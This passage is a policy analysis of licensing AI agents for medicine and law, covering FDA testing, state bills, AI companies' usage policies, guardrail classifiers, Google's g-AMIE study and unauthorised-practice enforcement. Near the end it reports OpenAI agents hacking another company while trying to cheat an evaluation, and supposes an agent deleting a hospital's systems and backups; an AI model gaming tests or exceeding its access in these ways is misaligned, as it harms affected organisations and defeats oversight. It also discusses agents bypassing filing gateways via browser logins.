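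Supervised practice would have to cover very many cases to reveal rare mistakes. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 visits, reviewers who check 250 visits have about a 22% chance of seeing one. They would need to check about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance. The FDA asked for comments on how to set sample sizes.

### When the licensed model changes

A doctor's skills change gradually, but a company can replace its AI model overnight. The new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one handled safely. The FDA would therefore evaluate the finished product, including its settings, not just the underlying model. A modified product could be retested against the original benchmarks.

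Cicero's bill requires companies to keep an unalterable record of every version for two years, so that the state can replay the reasoning behind a patient's treatment. But the requirement exempts components the company can't access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model. In many products, that component would produce the diagnosis. The company would have a record of its own instructions but might be unable to reproduce what the model did with them.

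Software has an advantage over doctors here because a regulator could retest it every night at little cost. Innolitics, which sells help with this kind of testing, proposed nightly tests to the FDA in 2024. It also supports relying more on monitoring after release, arguing that the cost of evidence beforehand can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, but its concern about small developers is plausible. However, monitoring may find a fault only after patients have encountered it. Lenz adds that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards for other devices.

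### One licence and a million visits

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 visits might make four or five such mistakes a year. An AI system with the same error rate would make about 1,000 in a million visits. Human doctors erring at that rate would also make about 1,000 in a million visits, so scale alone doesn't make the AI worse.

The AI is more likely to repeat the same mistake across clinics, though. Doctors train in different places and have different blind spots, so a second doctor may notice what the first missed, while a second clinic using the same model may repeat the error. But a company can correct a fault for every patient at once, and a regulator with good records may notice a pattern it would miss across 200 separate practices.

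Insurance coverage would have to increase with the number of patients the system serves. Cicero's bill gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example, though it tells the state to consider the number of patients. Three claims at the $1 million limit would use up the example policy. The bill also caps damages for harms such as pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases of gross negligence or worse, so patients would have less protection when evidence about the system is weakest.

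### The physicians' objection

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, opposes licensing AI as a physician. The full title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* includes the answer, "Not AI". In June 2026 the AMA's delegates resolved to seek laws requiring that AI be used "at the direction of the treating physician", according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). They also asked the AMA to study ideas for licensing autonomous AI. In October the AMA published a framework that requires AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce's *AMA* (2026).

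Some AMA members wanted a firmer position. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution proposed in the AMA's private-practice section, called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". It cited Doctronic's prescription pilot, Cicero's bill and the Healthy Technology Act.

Physician supervision is a strong safeguard when the doctor has time to do it. But Chevon Rariy, a physician on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that it was unrealistic to expect burnt-out clinicians to audit every AI output. Bergman adds that AI that only helps existing doctors can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands. If a clinic has no doctor, requiring one to direct the AI may prevent its patients from using the AI too.

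According to the JAMA opinion piece *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Bergman's co-author Wachter predicts in his recent book that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", below care from doctors who use AI. The piece disagrees with him. Even if Wachter is right, economy-class care could be an improvement for someone who now waits weeks for an appointment. It would be harder to defend if insurers steered people to it when a doctor was available.

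### Who suffers when the state suspends a licence?

Suspending a doctor's licence punishes the doctor through lost income and reputation, and the threat of it makes other doctors more careful. A model has no income or reputation to lose, but the company that owns it does, which is the best reason to license the company. Under existing AMA policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should also accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. Bressman and colleagues propose much the same for the most independent systems.

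Under Cicero's bill, the state can fine the company or suspend its licence, and must run criminal background checks on anyone who owns 10% or more of it. Those checks would make it harder for a disqualified owner to return under a new company name. The bill doesn't clearly stop a different company from seeking a licence for the same model, so a regulator would need to track models as well as companies. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models, which would help regulators do this.

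A regulator may hesitate to suspend a system that many clinics depend on. Cicero's bill requires each company to prepare for losing its licence by arranging insurance for later claims and a new custodian for patients' records. The custodian must receive the records within 72 hours. The bill doesn't require the company to arrange for another clinician, so a rural clinic without a doctor might have to send its patients elsewhere the day a suspension took effect.

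## Can the boundary be turned into a test that software or an auditor can run?

Software can check quite reliably whether an AI agent has performed a specific act, such as filing a document or ordering a drug. It is much worse at deciding whether a reply counts as professional advice, partly because the people who write the tests disagree about what to look for. AI companies face the same difficulty because they borrow heavily from licensing law in their usage policies.

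### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid people to build or offer tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This ban works like a practice restriction. The policies also forbid users to "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials", which works like a title restriction.

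The usage policy that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional involved. ChatGPT continued to answer medical and legal questions, though Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported that many users thought it would stop. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read the change as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability that left the tools working as before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* took a similar view.

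The current wording is a better fit for what ChatGPT does, because it covers people who build tools for others and not a tenant who asks about her own case. But oddly, a start-up that builds a tenants' chatbot on OpenAI's model may have to involve a lawyer, while ChatGPT can answer the same tenant without one. The clause also depends entirely on the law it refers to, so the start-up still has to work out what each state or country reserves for licensed professionals.

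Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. Anyone who uses Anthropic's models to provide a "high-risk" recommendation must have a qualified person review it before it reaches the individual, and must tell that individual that AI helped produce it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. The current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

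In law, high-risk recommendations include advising someone on their rights and preparing documents for them to sign or file. In medicine they include diagnosing a condition or adjusting a dose, and in finance they include telling someone to buy or sell a particular investment. Explaining "what a law says" is exempt if the model doesn't apply it to the individual's circumstances, which is roughly the line New York's courts drew for Norman Dacey's probate book. The reviewer needs a licence only where the law requires one for the underlying work. Otherwise training or experience is enough.

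By September 2023, Anthropic required professional review of legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. Its *Usage Policy Update* later clarified that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. The current policy is less clear about a tenant who asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about her own lease, because she is using it to get a recommendation but isn't providing one to anybody else.

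Google has no general ban on tailored advice. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare and law, and claims of expertise meant to deceive. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers Google's specialised health models, goes further and bans the "unlicensed practice of any vocation or profession", but it again relies on the law to define the offence.

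These policies give companies a reason to monitor their customers, and a customer who breaks them can lose access to the model. But they are a poor substitute for a public rule, because a medical board can't suspend anyone under Anthropic's policy, and outsiders have no register to check whether a start-up's lawyer reviewed its advice.

### A tenant's four requests

Suppose a company sells tenants an AI agent built on Claude. No lawyer works on the product, and the agent never claims to be one. A tenant who has received an eviction notice makes four requests in turn. The table classifies each request under New York's S7263, England's list of reserved activities and Anthropic's policy. The "answer" is her written response to her landlord's lawsuit. English courts call this document a defence.

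| Request | S7263 as introduced | S7263 as amended | England's list | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"What is an eviction?"** | Allowed | Allowed | Not reserved | No review needed |
| **"Is my notice valid?"** | Probably barred | Allowed | Not reserved | A qualified person must review the reply |
| **"Draft my answer"** | Probably barred | Allowed | Possibly reserved, if the company is paid | A qualified person must review the draft |
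| **"File it"** | Probably barred | Allowed | Probably reserved | Possibly exempt |

The amended bill allows everything the agent does because the agent doesn't impersonate a lawyer. But the bill only adds no new restrictions, and New York's ordinary ban on unauthorised practice would still apply.

Anthropic's policy exempts "carrying out a decision a person has already made", so filing is arguably exempt if a lawyer has reviewed the draft and the tenant has decided to file it. OpenAI's policy covers filing more directly. It requires human review before a tool automates a high-stakes action, and it lists "submissions" among its examples and law among its sensitive areas. It doesn't require the human to be a lawyer, so the tenant might satisfy it by reading the document and clicking a button.

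An auditor would struggle most with the tenant's question about her notice. If she describes the notice and the agent replies that it is invalid, the agent has applied law to her facts. But she could ask how many days' notice a landlord must give. The agent tells her 14, she sees that her notice gave her 10, and she draws the conclusion herself. An auditor who read the second conversation would find only general information, although the tenant learned the same thing from it.

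To automate the table, a company would also need to know where each user lives and which column applies. Software that correctly flags the notice question under the original New York bill would be wrong every time it flagged that question in England.

### Two definitions of specialised advice

No company can have lawyers read millions of chats, so companies use guardrail classifiers, which are models that detect whether a request or reply falls in a restricted category. The best-known categories for professional advice have a common origin but opposite rules on disclaimers.

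AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. Its official test sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and counts the replies that break its rules. One hazard is "specialized advice" on health, law, finance or elections. A reply may contain such advice if it also warns that the advice may be unreliable and that the user should consult a professional (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

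Raters must ignore whether the advice is true. If a chatbot tells the tenant she has 30 days to answer the lawsuit when she has ten, the reply can be acceptable if it also tells her to check with a lawyer. A reply that gave the correct deadline without referring her to a lawyer would be a violation. Like the Texas exemption for legal software, this test is easy to check but reveals almost nothing about the quality of the help.

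Chatbots have also become less likely to include medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to language models from several years. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to just under 1% for those from 2025. The answers themselves may well have improved, but a disclaimer is a poor thing for a regulator to rely on, since companies can drop it from one version of a model to the next. They can restore it just as easily by adding a stock sentence that users soon learn to skip.

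Llama Guard, a family of classifiers from Meta, is stricter. Llama Guard 4 reads a conversation, labels the latest message "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories it violates. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the advice category only as content containing "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", with no exception for disclaimers. Meta nevertheless based its categories on the MLCommons list, according to the model card hosted by NVIDIA. "Your notice looks too short, but check with a lawyer" would therefore pass AILuminate but fail Llama Guard.

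A company that uses Llama Guard can rewrite its description of specialised advice to suit the product, and MLCommons lets testers leave specialised advice out where it isn't relevant. Both options are sensible for a hospital that wants its software to discuss treatment. They also mean that an outsider can learn very little from a company's claim to have "passed" a check for specialised advice without knowing the definition it used.

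Other classifiers are designed to follow the law more closely. *GLiGuard* (2026) has a category called "Regulated Advice", which covers the "unauthorized provision" of legal, medical, financial or similar guidance. A guard model from NVIDIA has one called "Unauthorized Advice". But a classifier given only the conversation can't detect whether anyone authorised the advice, because the reply could be worded the same whether or not a lawyer had approved it.

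### How far can the labels be trusted?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on those labels. For AILuminate, three people rated each sampled reply as violating or not, and the majority decided. MLCommons then used these examples to train some of the models that jointly judge new replies. It tuned them to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues name errors by these models as the largest source of uncertainty they had observed, but don't give a separate error rate for specialised advice.

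AILuminate mostly grades chatbots relative to reference systems that the same judges have marked, so the judges' false alarms partly cancel out. That works for comparing products but doesn't help a regulator who wants to know how many violations one product commits. The benchmark also tests one prompt and reply at a time, so it would miss a conversation that moves from general information to the user's own case over several messages.

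Meta has published error rates for the advice category, but only for an old model, Llama Guard 2, from 2024. Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces its model card. On Meta's own test, the model missed 19.2% of the replies that contained specialised advice and should have been flagged, and its false-positive rate for the category was 0.9%. The card for Llama Guard 4 gives only averages across 13 categories. On English text, that model caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. The tests differ, so the figures don't show that the newer model is worse at spotting advice.

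People often disagree about such labels too. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) measured how often three raters did not all agree on how to label a conversation. For harassment, human raters split in about 43 of every 1,000 conversations. For non-violent crime, they split in 301, while three AI models working from a detailed written definition split in 84.

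The study didn't test professional advice, but advice seems likely to resemble non-violent crime more than harassment, because a rater has to know some law to apply the category. The result suggests that a long, explicit definition would help. It doesn't show that the AI raters were right, since three models can agree perfectly on the same misreading.

*GLiGuard* reports that its developers inspected a sample of the classifier's mistakes and judged many of the false alarms defensible because the benchmark's labels were debatable. The developers have a reason to favor their own classifier, but the problem is real. If two competent lawyers would label some chats differently, nobody can determine the classifier's true error rate on those chats.

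*GuardSet-X* (2025) comes closer to licensing, because it tests guard models against written policies that include the California and Florida bars' rules. The models tended to miss violations more often than they raised false alarms. Their performance varied widely between categories, and most remained vulnerable to users who disguised a request.

### What the errors mean in 10,000 chats

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when most chats are harmless. Suppose the tenants' company handles 10,000 chats, and 5% of them contain advice it may not give. Its classifier catches 95% of those chats (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of the rest (its specificity).

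The classifier catches 475 of the 500 chats with forbidden advice and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 285 of the 9,500 permitted chats, or 3%. The table compares these counts with what they would be at the error rates Meta has published for Llama Guard.

| Error rates used | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The company's classifier** | 475 | 25 | 285 | 5 in 8 |
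| **Llama Guard 2, specialised advice** | 404 | 96 | 86 | 4 in 5 |
| **Llama Guard 4, average of 13 categories** | 345 | 155 | 1,045 | 1 in 4 |

The results also depend on how common forbidden advice is. If only 1% of chats contained it, the company's classifier would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 297 others, so about three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes.

The effect of those mistakes depends on how the company handles flagged chats. If it blocks the reply, 285 tenants with legitimate questions get a refusal. If it sends all 760 flagged chats to a lawyer who spends five minutes on each, the review takes about 63 hours. A large firm could afford that, but a free service for tenants might not be able to.

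An outside auditor would also have trouble finding the 25 misses among the 9,240 chats that the classifier passed. An auditor who read 300 of those chats at random would have about a 44% chance of seeing none of the misses. Reading more would help, but each chat has to be reviewed by someone who knows housing law.

Licensing statutes make this harder because they generally don't allow for an error rate. A New York prosecutor needs to prove only one prohibited act, so the company could catch 95% of forbidden advice and still commit 25 violations. A regulator could instead set an acceptable rate in advance, as Utah did for Legion Health's prescription renewals. That would be a much fairer target for software, but the regulator would have to accept openly that some unlawful advice will get through.

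### A system that had to keep its diagnosis to itself

Google has tested whether an AI system can avoid giving individual medical advice throughout a consultation. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that questions patients but may not give them such advice. They defined individual advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes, that is tailored to the patient.

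The system has three agents. A dialogue agent asks about symptoms and history, works out possible diagnoses and asks further questions to decide between them. A guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient sees it and, if it finds individual advice, rewrites the reply up to three times. After the conversation, a third agent writes up the case, with a diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician then edits these and decides whether to send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

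At the researchers' request, a laboratory that runs clinical skills exams wrote 60 scenarios for actors to play as patients in text chats. The actors knew not to expect a diagnosis but were instructed to raise concerns and ask questions anyway. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give individual advice. Other physicians reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had taken the history, and another group of physicians rated the results.

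g-AMIE avoided individual advice in 90.0% of consultations. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants managed 91.7%, and the physicians only 71.7%. In other words, g-AMIE broke the rule in six of 60 consultations, the nurses and assistants in five and the physicians in 17. When g-AMIE did break it, raters usually found only one piece of advice in the conversation.

The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, who normally give patients a diagnosis and had to hold back while working in an unfamiliar way. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably understates what clinicians can do. Still, trained people given a clear written definition broke the rule in more than a quarter of their consultations, which suggests that the limit is unnatural in conversation.

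g-AMIE's own rate isn't reassuring as a legal safeguard. With 60 consultations, its long-run rate of compliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. Google had written a detailed definition, added examples, tuned the guardrail on labelled conversations and checked every message, and the system still gave forbidden advice in one consultation in ten. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, so a current system might do better.

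g-AMIE was still useful under the restriction. Its questions covered 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, compared with 52% and 40% for the two groups of clinicians. According to an automated comparison with the scenarios' correct answers, its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, well above the rate for either group. History-taking therefore looks like a task that regulators could leave to supervised software, if they can tolerate occasional lapses into advice.

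### Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Anthropic's policy and much of licensing law assume that a qualified reviewer improves what the AI produces. The g-AMIE study only modestly supports this. The overseeing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13.

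Some of those edits had other purposes. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes, for example by removing the reasoning behind a diagnosis, or added advice to seek more urgent care. But the independent raters approved of the overseeing physician's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their most common complaint was that the physician hadn't edited the notes appropriately.

The edits made more difference to the human clinicians' work and tended to improve their diagnoses, as one would expect if g-AMIE's first drafts were already better. A reviewer less accurate than the software will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, even with a licence. The review may still be worthwhile, because the physician can be held accountable and might catch a rare, serious error that 60 scenarios wouldn't reveal.

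Reviewing a g-AMIE case also took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If companies have to pay for review, they will want to reduce that time further, and Anthropic's requirement that a person "meaningfully review" each recommendation sets no minimum time. An auditor can confirm from a log that a physician opened the case and pressed "approve", but finding out whether the review did any good requires another expert, as it does with an engineer's seal.

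### Controlling the tools

Limits on an agent's tools avoid most of these problems, because an agent without access to a court's filing system can't file anything there, whatever it writes. Anthropic's policy takes this approach to machinery. When its models control equipment that could injure someone, "the equipment or a controller independent of model output" must enforce limits on things such as speed, force or dose, so that a pump won't deliver a dangerous dose even if the model requests one.

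The same design would suit reserved acts. Suppose the tenants' company puts a gateway between its agent and the court's electronic filing system:

1. The agent sends the gateway the finished answer and the case number.
2. The gateway asks the tenant to approve that exact version. If the law requires a lawyer, it asks for the lawyer's approval too.
3. It looks up the lawyer's licence in the state's register.
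4. It files the document if everything is in order, refuses if not, and records the outcome.

If the agent changes a word after the lawyer has approved the document, the gateway has to request the lawyer's approval again. An auditor can then compare the court's list of filings with the gateway's log, without having to read the chats or decide what counts as legal advice. Any filing without a matching approval is a breach.

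A prescribing gateway could accept only renewals of listed drugs at an unchanged dose, which are the terms Utah set for Doctronic. A broker could reject any order that the customer hadn't approved or that exceeded a set amount. These checks compare a drug name, a number or a signature with a list or limit, so they rarely make the kind of errors a classifier makes. Doctronic's other safeguard, sending complicated cases to a physician, still depends on judgment.

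A gateway can only stop actions that pass through it. Many agents can use a web browser, and one that has the tenant's password could log in to the court's website as her. To the court, the filing would appear to come from a tenant representing herself. To prevent that, the company would have to block the agent's access to her password and the court's site, or the court would have to require a separate login for software. Anthropic leaves this to its customers, who are responsible for what their agents do through "tools, browsers, or connected systems".

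The gateway also can't catch bad advice that the tenant acts on herself. If the agent told her to file a hopeless answer at the courthouse and she did, the gateway would log nothing.

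## What do licensing limits miss, and what do they block without need?

Licensing rules do not cover most of the harm that AI agents can do outside the licensed professions, and they block some cheap help that nobody has shown to be harmful. They also depend on enforcers who have little money, seldom hear from injured clients and often belong to the profession they protect. Most of the evidence concerns human practitioners, and the most detailed evidence comes from law.

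### Who complains about unlicensed practice?

As a student in the 1970s, the Stanford law professor Deborah Rhode worked at a legal aid office in New Haven, Connecticut. The office had so many divorce cases that it took new ones on only one day a month. Private lawyers charged the equivalent of $2,000 to $3,000 for an uncontested divorce, which involved three forms and a hearing that lasted four minutes on average. The office prepared a do-it-yourself kit, but the plan ended when local bar officials threatened to file charges of unauthorised practice.

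*Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (Rhode and Ricca, 2014) reports a survey of officials who enforce the rules against unauthorised practice of law in 42 states and the District of Columbia. In 42% of the jurisdictions that answered the question, lawyers made at least half of the complaints. Most officials (84%) thought unauthorised practice threatened the public, yet 69% couldn't recall a case of serious injury in the past year. Almost all of those who could mentioned immigration fraud, typically by someone who took a client's money and did nothing.

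Judges didn't often consider harm either. In 103 court decisions from the previous ten years, Rhode and Ricca found that judges analysed actual or possible harm in only a quarter and considered whether the work met a public need in 11%.

The findings don't prove that unlicensed help is safe. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the person who made it dies, and undocumented immigrants have good reason to avoid officials, so they may not report harm. A Missouri official told the researchers, "I don't know how often it goes wrong", and didn't know how often it went right either. Cases that came from customers and involved a specific injury also made up a larger share than in Rhode's *Policing the Professional Monopoly* (1981), where they were only 2% of 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints.

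Lawyers are even less likely to notice bad advice from a chatbot. They can see a competitor's advertisement or an opponent's strange motion, but they can't see a private chat in which software tells a tenant to ignore a deadline.

### What enforcers can afford

Nine jurisdictions reported that enforcement was inactive or didn't exist. Of the jurisdictions that gave figures to Rhode and Ricca, 88% took ten or fewer cases a year to court. When asked what would help, officials most often said more resources. The Missouri official noted that Florida's budget for policing unauthorised practice was larger than her entire office's budget.

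The survey dates from 2013, and figures for what boards now spend on AI are hard to find. Catching a false title seems to cost very little, since Pennsylvania needed one investigator and a free account in its case against Character Technologies. Monitoring advice would cost far more. At the error rates assumed for the tenants' company, a service that handled a million chats a day would flag 76,000 of them, and reviewing each for five minutes would occupy about 790 lawyers full-time.

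Even a well-funded board might spend the money badly. Rebecca Allensworth, a Vanderbilt law professor, spent four years observing licensing boards in Tennessee. She told Freakonomics Radio that the boards rely on customers to report bad professionals, although licensing exists because customers can't judge professional work. Licence fees pay investigators' salaries, so board members have a reason to keep investigations cheap for their colleagues. After federal agents arrested about 30 Tennessee professionals for dealing opioids, she watched the boards take no action in meeting after meeting.

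### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Most licensing boards consist largely of people who earn their living from the work they regulate. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, counted 1,790 state licensing boards and found that the law required 1,515 of them, or 85%, to have a majority of active licence holders. Professionals probably control an even higher share, because seats for outsiders often stay empty and some boards don't let outsiders vote.

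The leading case on such boards concerned teeth whitening in North Carolina. Non-dentists had begun to offer the service more cheaply, and dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, which practising dentists controlled. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, most of these complaints were about low prices and few were about possible harm. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop.

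The FTC accused the board of breaking competition law. The board claimed the immunity that states have, because federal antitrust law generally doesn't stop a state from restricting competition as a matter of policy. The FTC's commissioners ruled that this immunity didn't apply. The board also argued that it was protecting the public from unauthorised dentistry and from cheaper, lower-quality work. An FTC judge rejected all the board's justifications and found that the letters had removed a lower-cost alternative, according to Antitrust News & Notes (2011). He treated the argument about unauthorised dentistry as another form of the immunity claim. The FTC (2011) announced in December that the full commission had unanimously found the board's conduct illegal.

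In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a board controlled by active members of the profession is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Justice Kennedy wrote that such people "cannot be allowed to regulate their own markets free from antitrust accountability", as quoted in *Supreme Court says 'open wide' to North Carolina teeth-whitening business* (Doyle, 2015). The dissenters thought it was enough that the legislature had made the board a state agency.

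The ruling didn't strike down any licensing law. A state can keep its board's immunity by reviewing the board's decisions, and an unsupervised board breaks the law only if it unreasonably restrains competition. But a board of practising doctors that wrote to AI companies ordering them to stop discussing symptoms would be in much the same position as the dentists. Pennsylvania's medical board took less risk by asking a court to decide.

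The distinction matters because enforcers usually send letters rather than go to court. Close to half of the officials in Rhode and Ricca's survey reported settling most or almost all of their cases informally, without a judge, typically with a warning or a demand to stop. A start-up may well comply with a demand that it could have defeated in court.

### The boards' answer

Boards reply that practitioners complain because they can recognise bad work. A probate lawyer, for example, can spot a useless will when the family can't. The general counsel of the Utah State Bar told Rhode and Ricca that "regardless of the complainant's motivation, the practice is still unauthorized". Boards also argue that regulating a profession requires knowing it well.

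These are good answers to an individual complaint, because a competitor can be right even when acting out of greed. They are a weaker defence of a board's priorities, because a board that acts mainly on competitors' complaints will learn more about lower-priced rivals than about injured clients. Allensworth accepts that dangerous work requiring professional judgment should need a licence, but she thinks boards lack expertise in regulation. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work* reports that she wants boards to have more resources and outside members, or states to take over the decisions.

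Licensing boards can depend less on complaints when they regulate AI, because an official can put the same 200 questions to every large chatbot and ask doctors to judge the answers. The doctors would provide expertise but would not choose which chatbots to examine.

### What the restrictions cost

The evidence that licensing raises prices is stronger than the evidence that it raises quality. Allensworth cites an estimate by the economist Morris Kleiner that licensing costs American consumers at least $116 billion a year. Kleiner inferred the figure from the higher wages of licensed workers, so it is mostly money transferred from customers to practitioners. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, found that licensing significantly raised licensed workers' hourly earnings in 36 states and had no detectable effect in the other 14. Research on quality is mixed at best, according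 to the Archbridge Institute's *Book Review* of Allensworth's recent book.

Some of the strongest evidence on quality comes from Britain, where people without a licence are allowed to give most kinds of legal advice. Rhode and Ricca describe a study of low-income clients with problems such as housing, employment and welfare benefits. Non-lawyers generally got better results than lawyers and left clients more satisfied. The researchers concluded that specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. That supports the case for a tested tool that handles only evictions, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot that answers questions on everything.

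Many people who might ask a chatbot for advice have no professional to ask instead. Rhode and Ricca cite a survey in which 75% of litigants in New York City's family courts had no lawyer. Many adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. A ban on AI advice protects these people only if the advice is worse than what they would do on their own. An AI's exam scores can't show whether it is, partly because a frightened patient may misread a correct reply.

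### More lawsuits without lawyers

Self-representation in federal civil cases rose after the public got access to AI legal help. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party stayed at around 11% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The annual number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490. The growth was concentrated in fields such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where a person can start a case by telling a well-organised story. It was almost absent from patent and securities cases.

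Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Households have fallen further behind on their debts, which leaves more people unable to afford a lawyer. The federal government also does less to enforce consumer and civil rights law, so people have to sue for themselves.

Neither explanation fits the timing and pattern very well. People who fall behind on debts usually become defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while that of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. The retreat in enforcement that Georgetown Law describes began in 2025, after the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year ending in September 2024. Hardship could still explain part of the rise, since it also affects people with claims of their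 own.

Detecting AI in the documents is harder than counting cases. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers, and the flagged share rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Such results need caution, because Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method on filings with invented citations, where somebody had almost certainly used AI. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share in San Francisco. Both counties' figures exclude debt-collection cases.

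### Does the help work?

Self-represented plaintiffs who use AI don't seem to win more often. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that had strong signs of AI drafting with other self-represented complaints from the same period. The AI-flagged complaints contained many more citations, but judges dismissed 61.1% of those cases, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people filing for the first time in the sample, so a few habitual litigants can't account for them.

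Someone with a weak claim may have turned to a chatbot because every lawyer refused the case, so the comparison doesn't show that AI made the cases worse. Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after the arrival of AI and found similar results in both periods. Among cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

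People can benefit from AI help in a lawsuit without winning it. They may get a worthwhile settlement, or may value finally being able to explain a grievance to a judge. Zhong, a software manager at Google who used AI to sue alongside his son, told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" for someone who speaks English as a second language (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). He had some early success.

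Some of the burden falls on opponents and courts. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI, partly because there were more cases and partly because entries per case rose by 38%. Cases with lawyers on both sides produced 23% more entries each, so lawyers may be using AI to write more too. The cases took no longer to finish, which suggests that courts were coping. But judges are starting to object. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings.

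Licensing law isn't well suited to preventing baseless AI-drafted court filings. People who represent themselves are exempt, and a ban on AI drafting would stop sensible first-time claims along with hopeless ones. It also wouldn't stop lawyers from misusing AI. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three Florida judges criticised a family attorney for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments". Courts can deal with abuse more directly by fining the person who signs a baseless motion or requiring a repeat offender to get permission before filing again.

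### Damage in work that needs no licence

An AI agent can do great harm without entering a licensed field. Kalish reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked another company while trying to cheat an evaluation. No professional board had authority over the episode, because people don't need a licence to run software or test its security.

Ordinary software work carries similar risks. If a hospital asks an agent to tidy its servers and the agent deletes the appointment system and the backups, patients may miss treatment, even though the agent hasn't diagnosed or prescribed anything. Laws against hacking may not help either, since they usually require intentional unauthorised access, and the hospital gave the agent its password.

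Limiting what the agent can delete and keeping backups it can't reach would address the risk more directly than extending licences to all such work. Licensing would be a poor solution because the category would include everyone who administers a website, and states would need new boards to define and supervise it.

### A task divided among several agents

Some services that would need a licence as a whole can be divided into parts that don't. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her eviction notice is valid. She uses four products from different companies:

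1. A legal reference tool tells her that landlords must give 14 days' notice.
2. A document reader extracts two dates from a photograph of her notice.
3. A calendar tool calculates that the dates are ten days apart.
4. A form-filler copies a defence that she has selected into the court's form.

The first product gives general information and the other three do clerical work. Together they give her roughly what a short consultation with a lawyer would.

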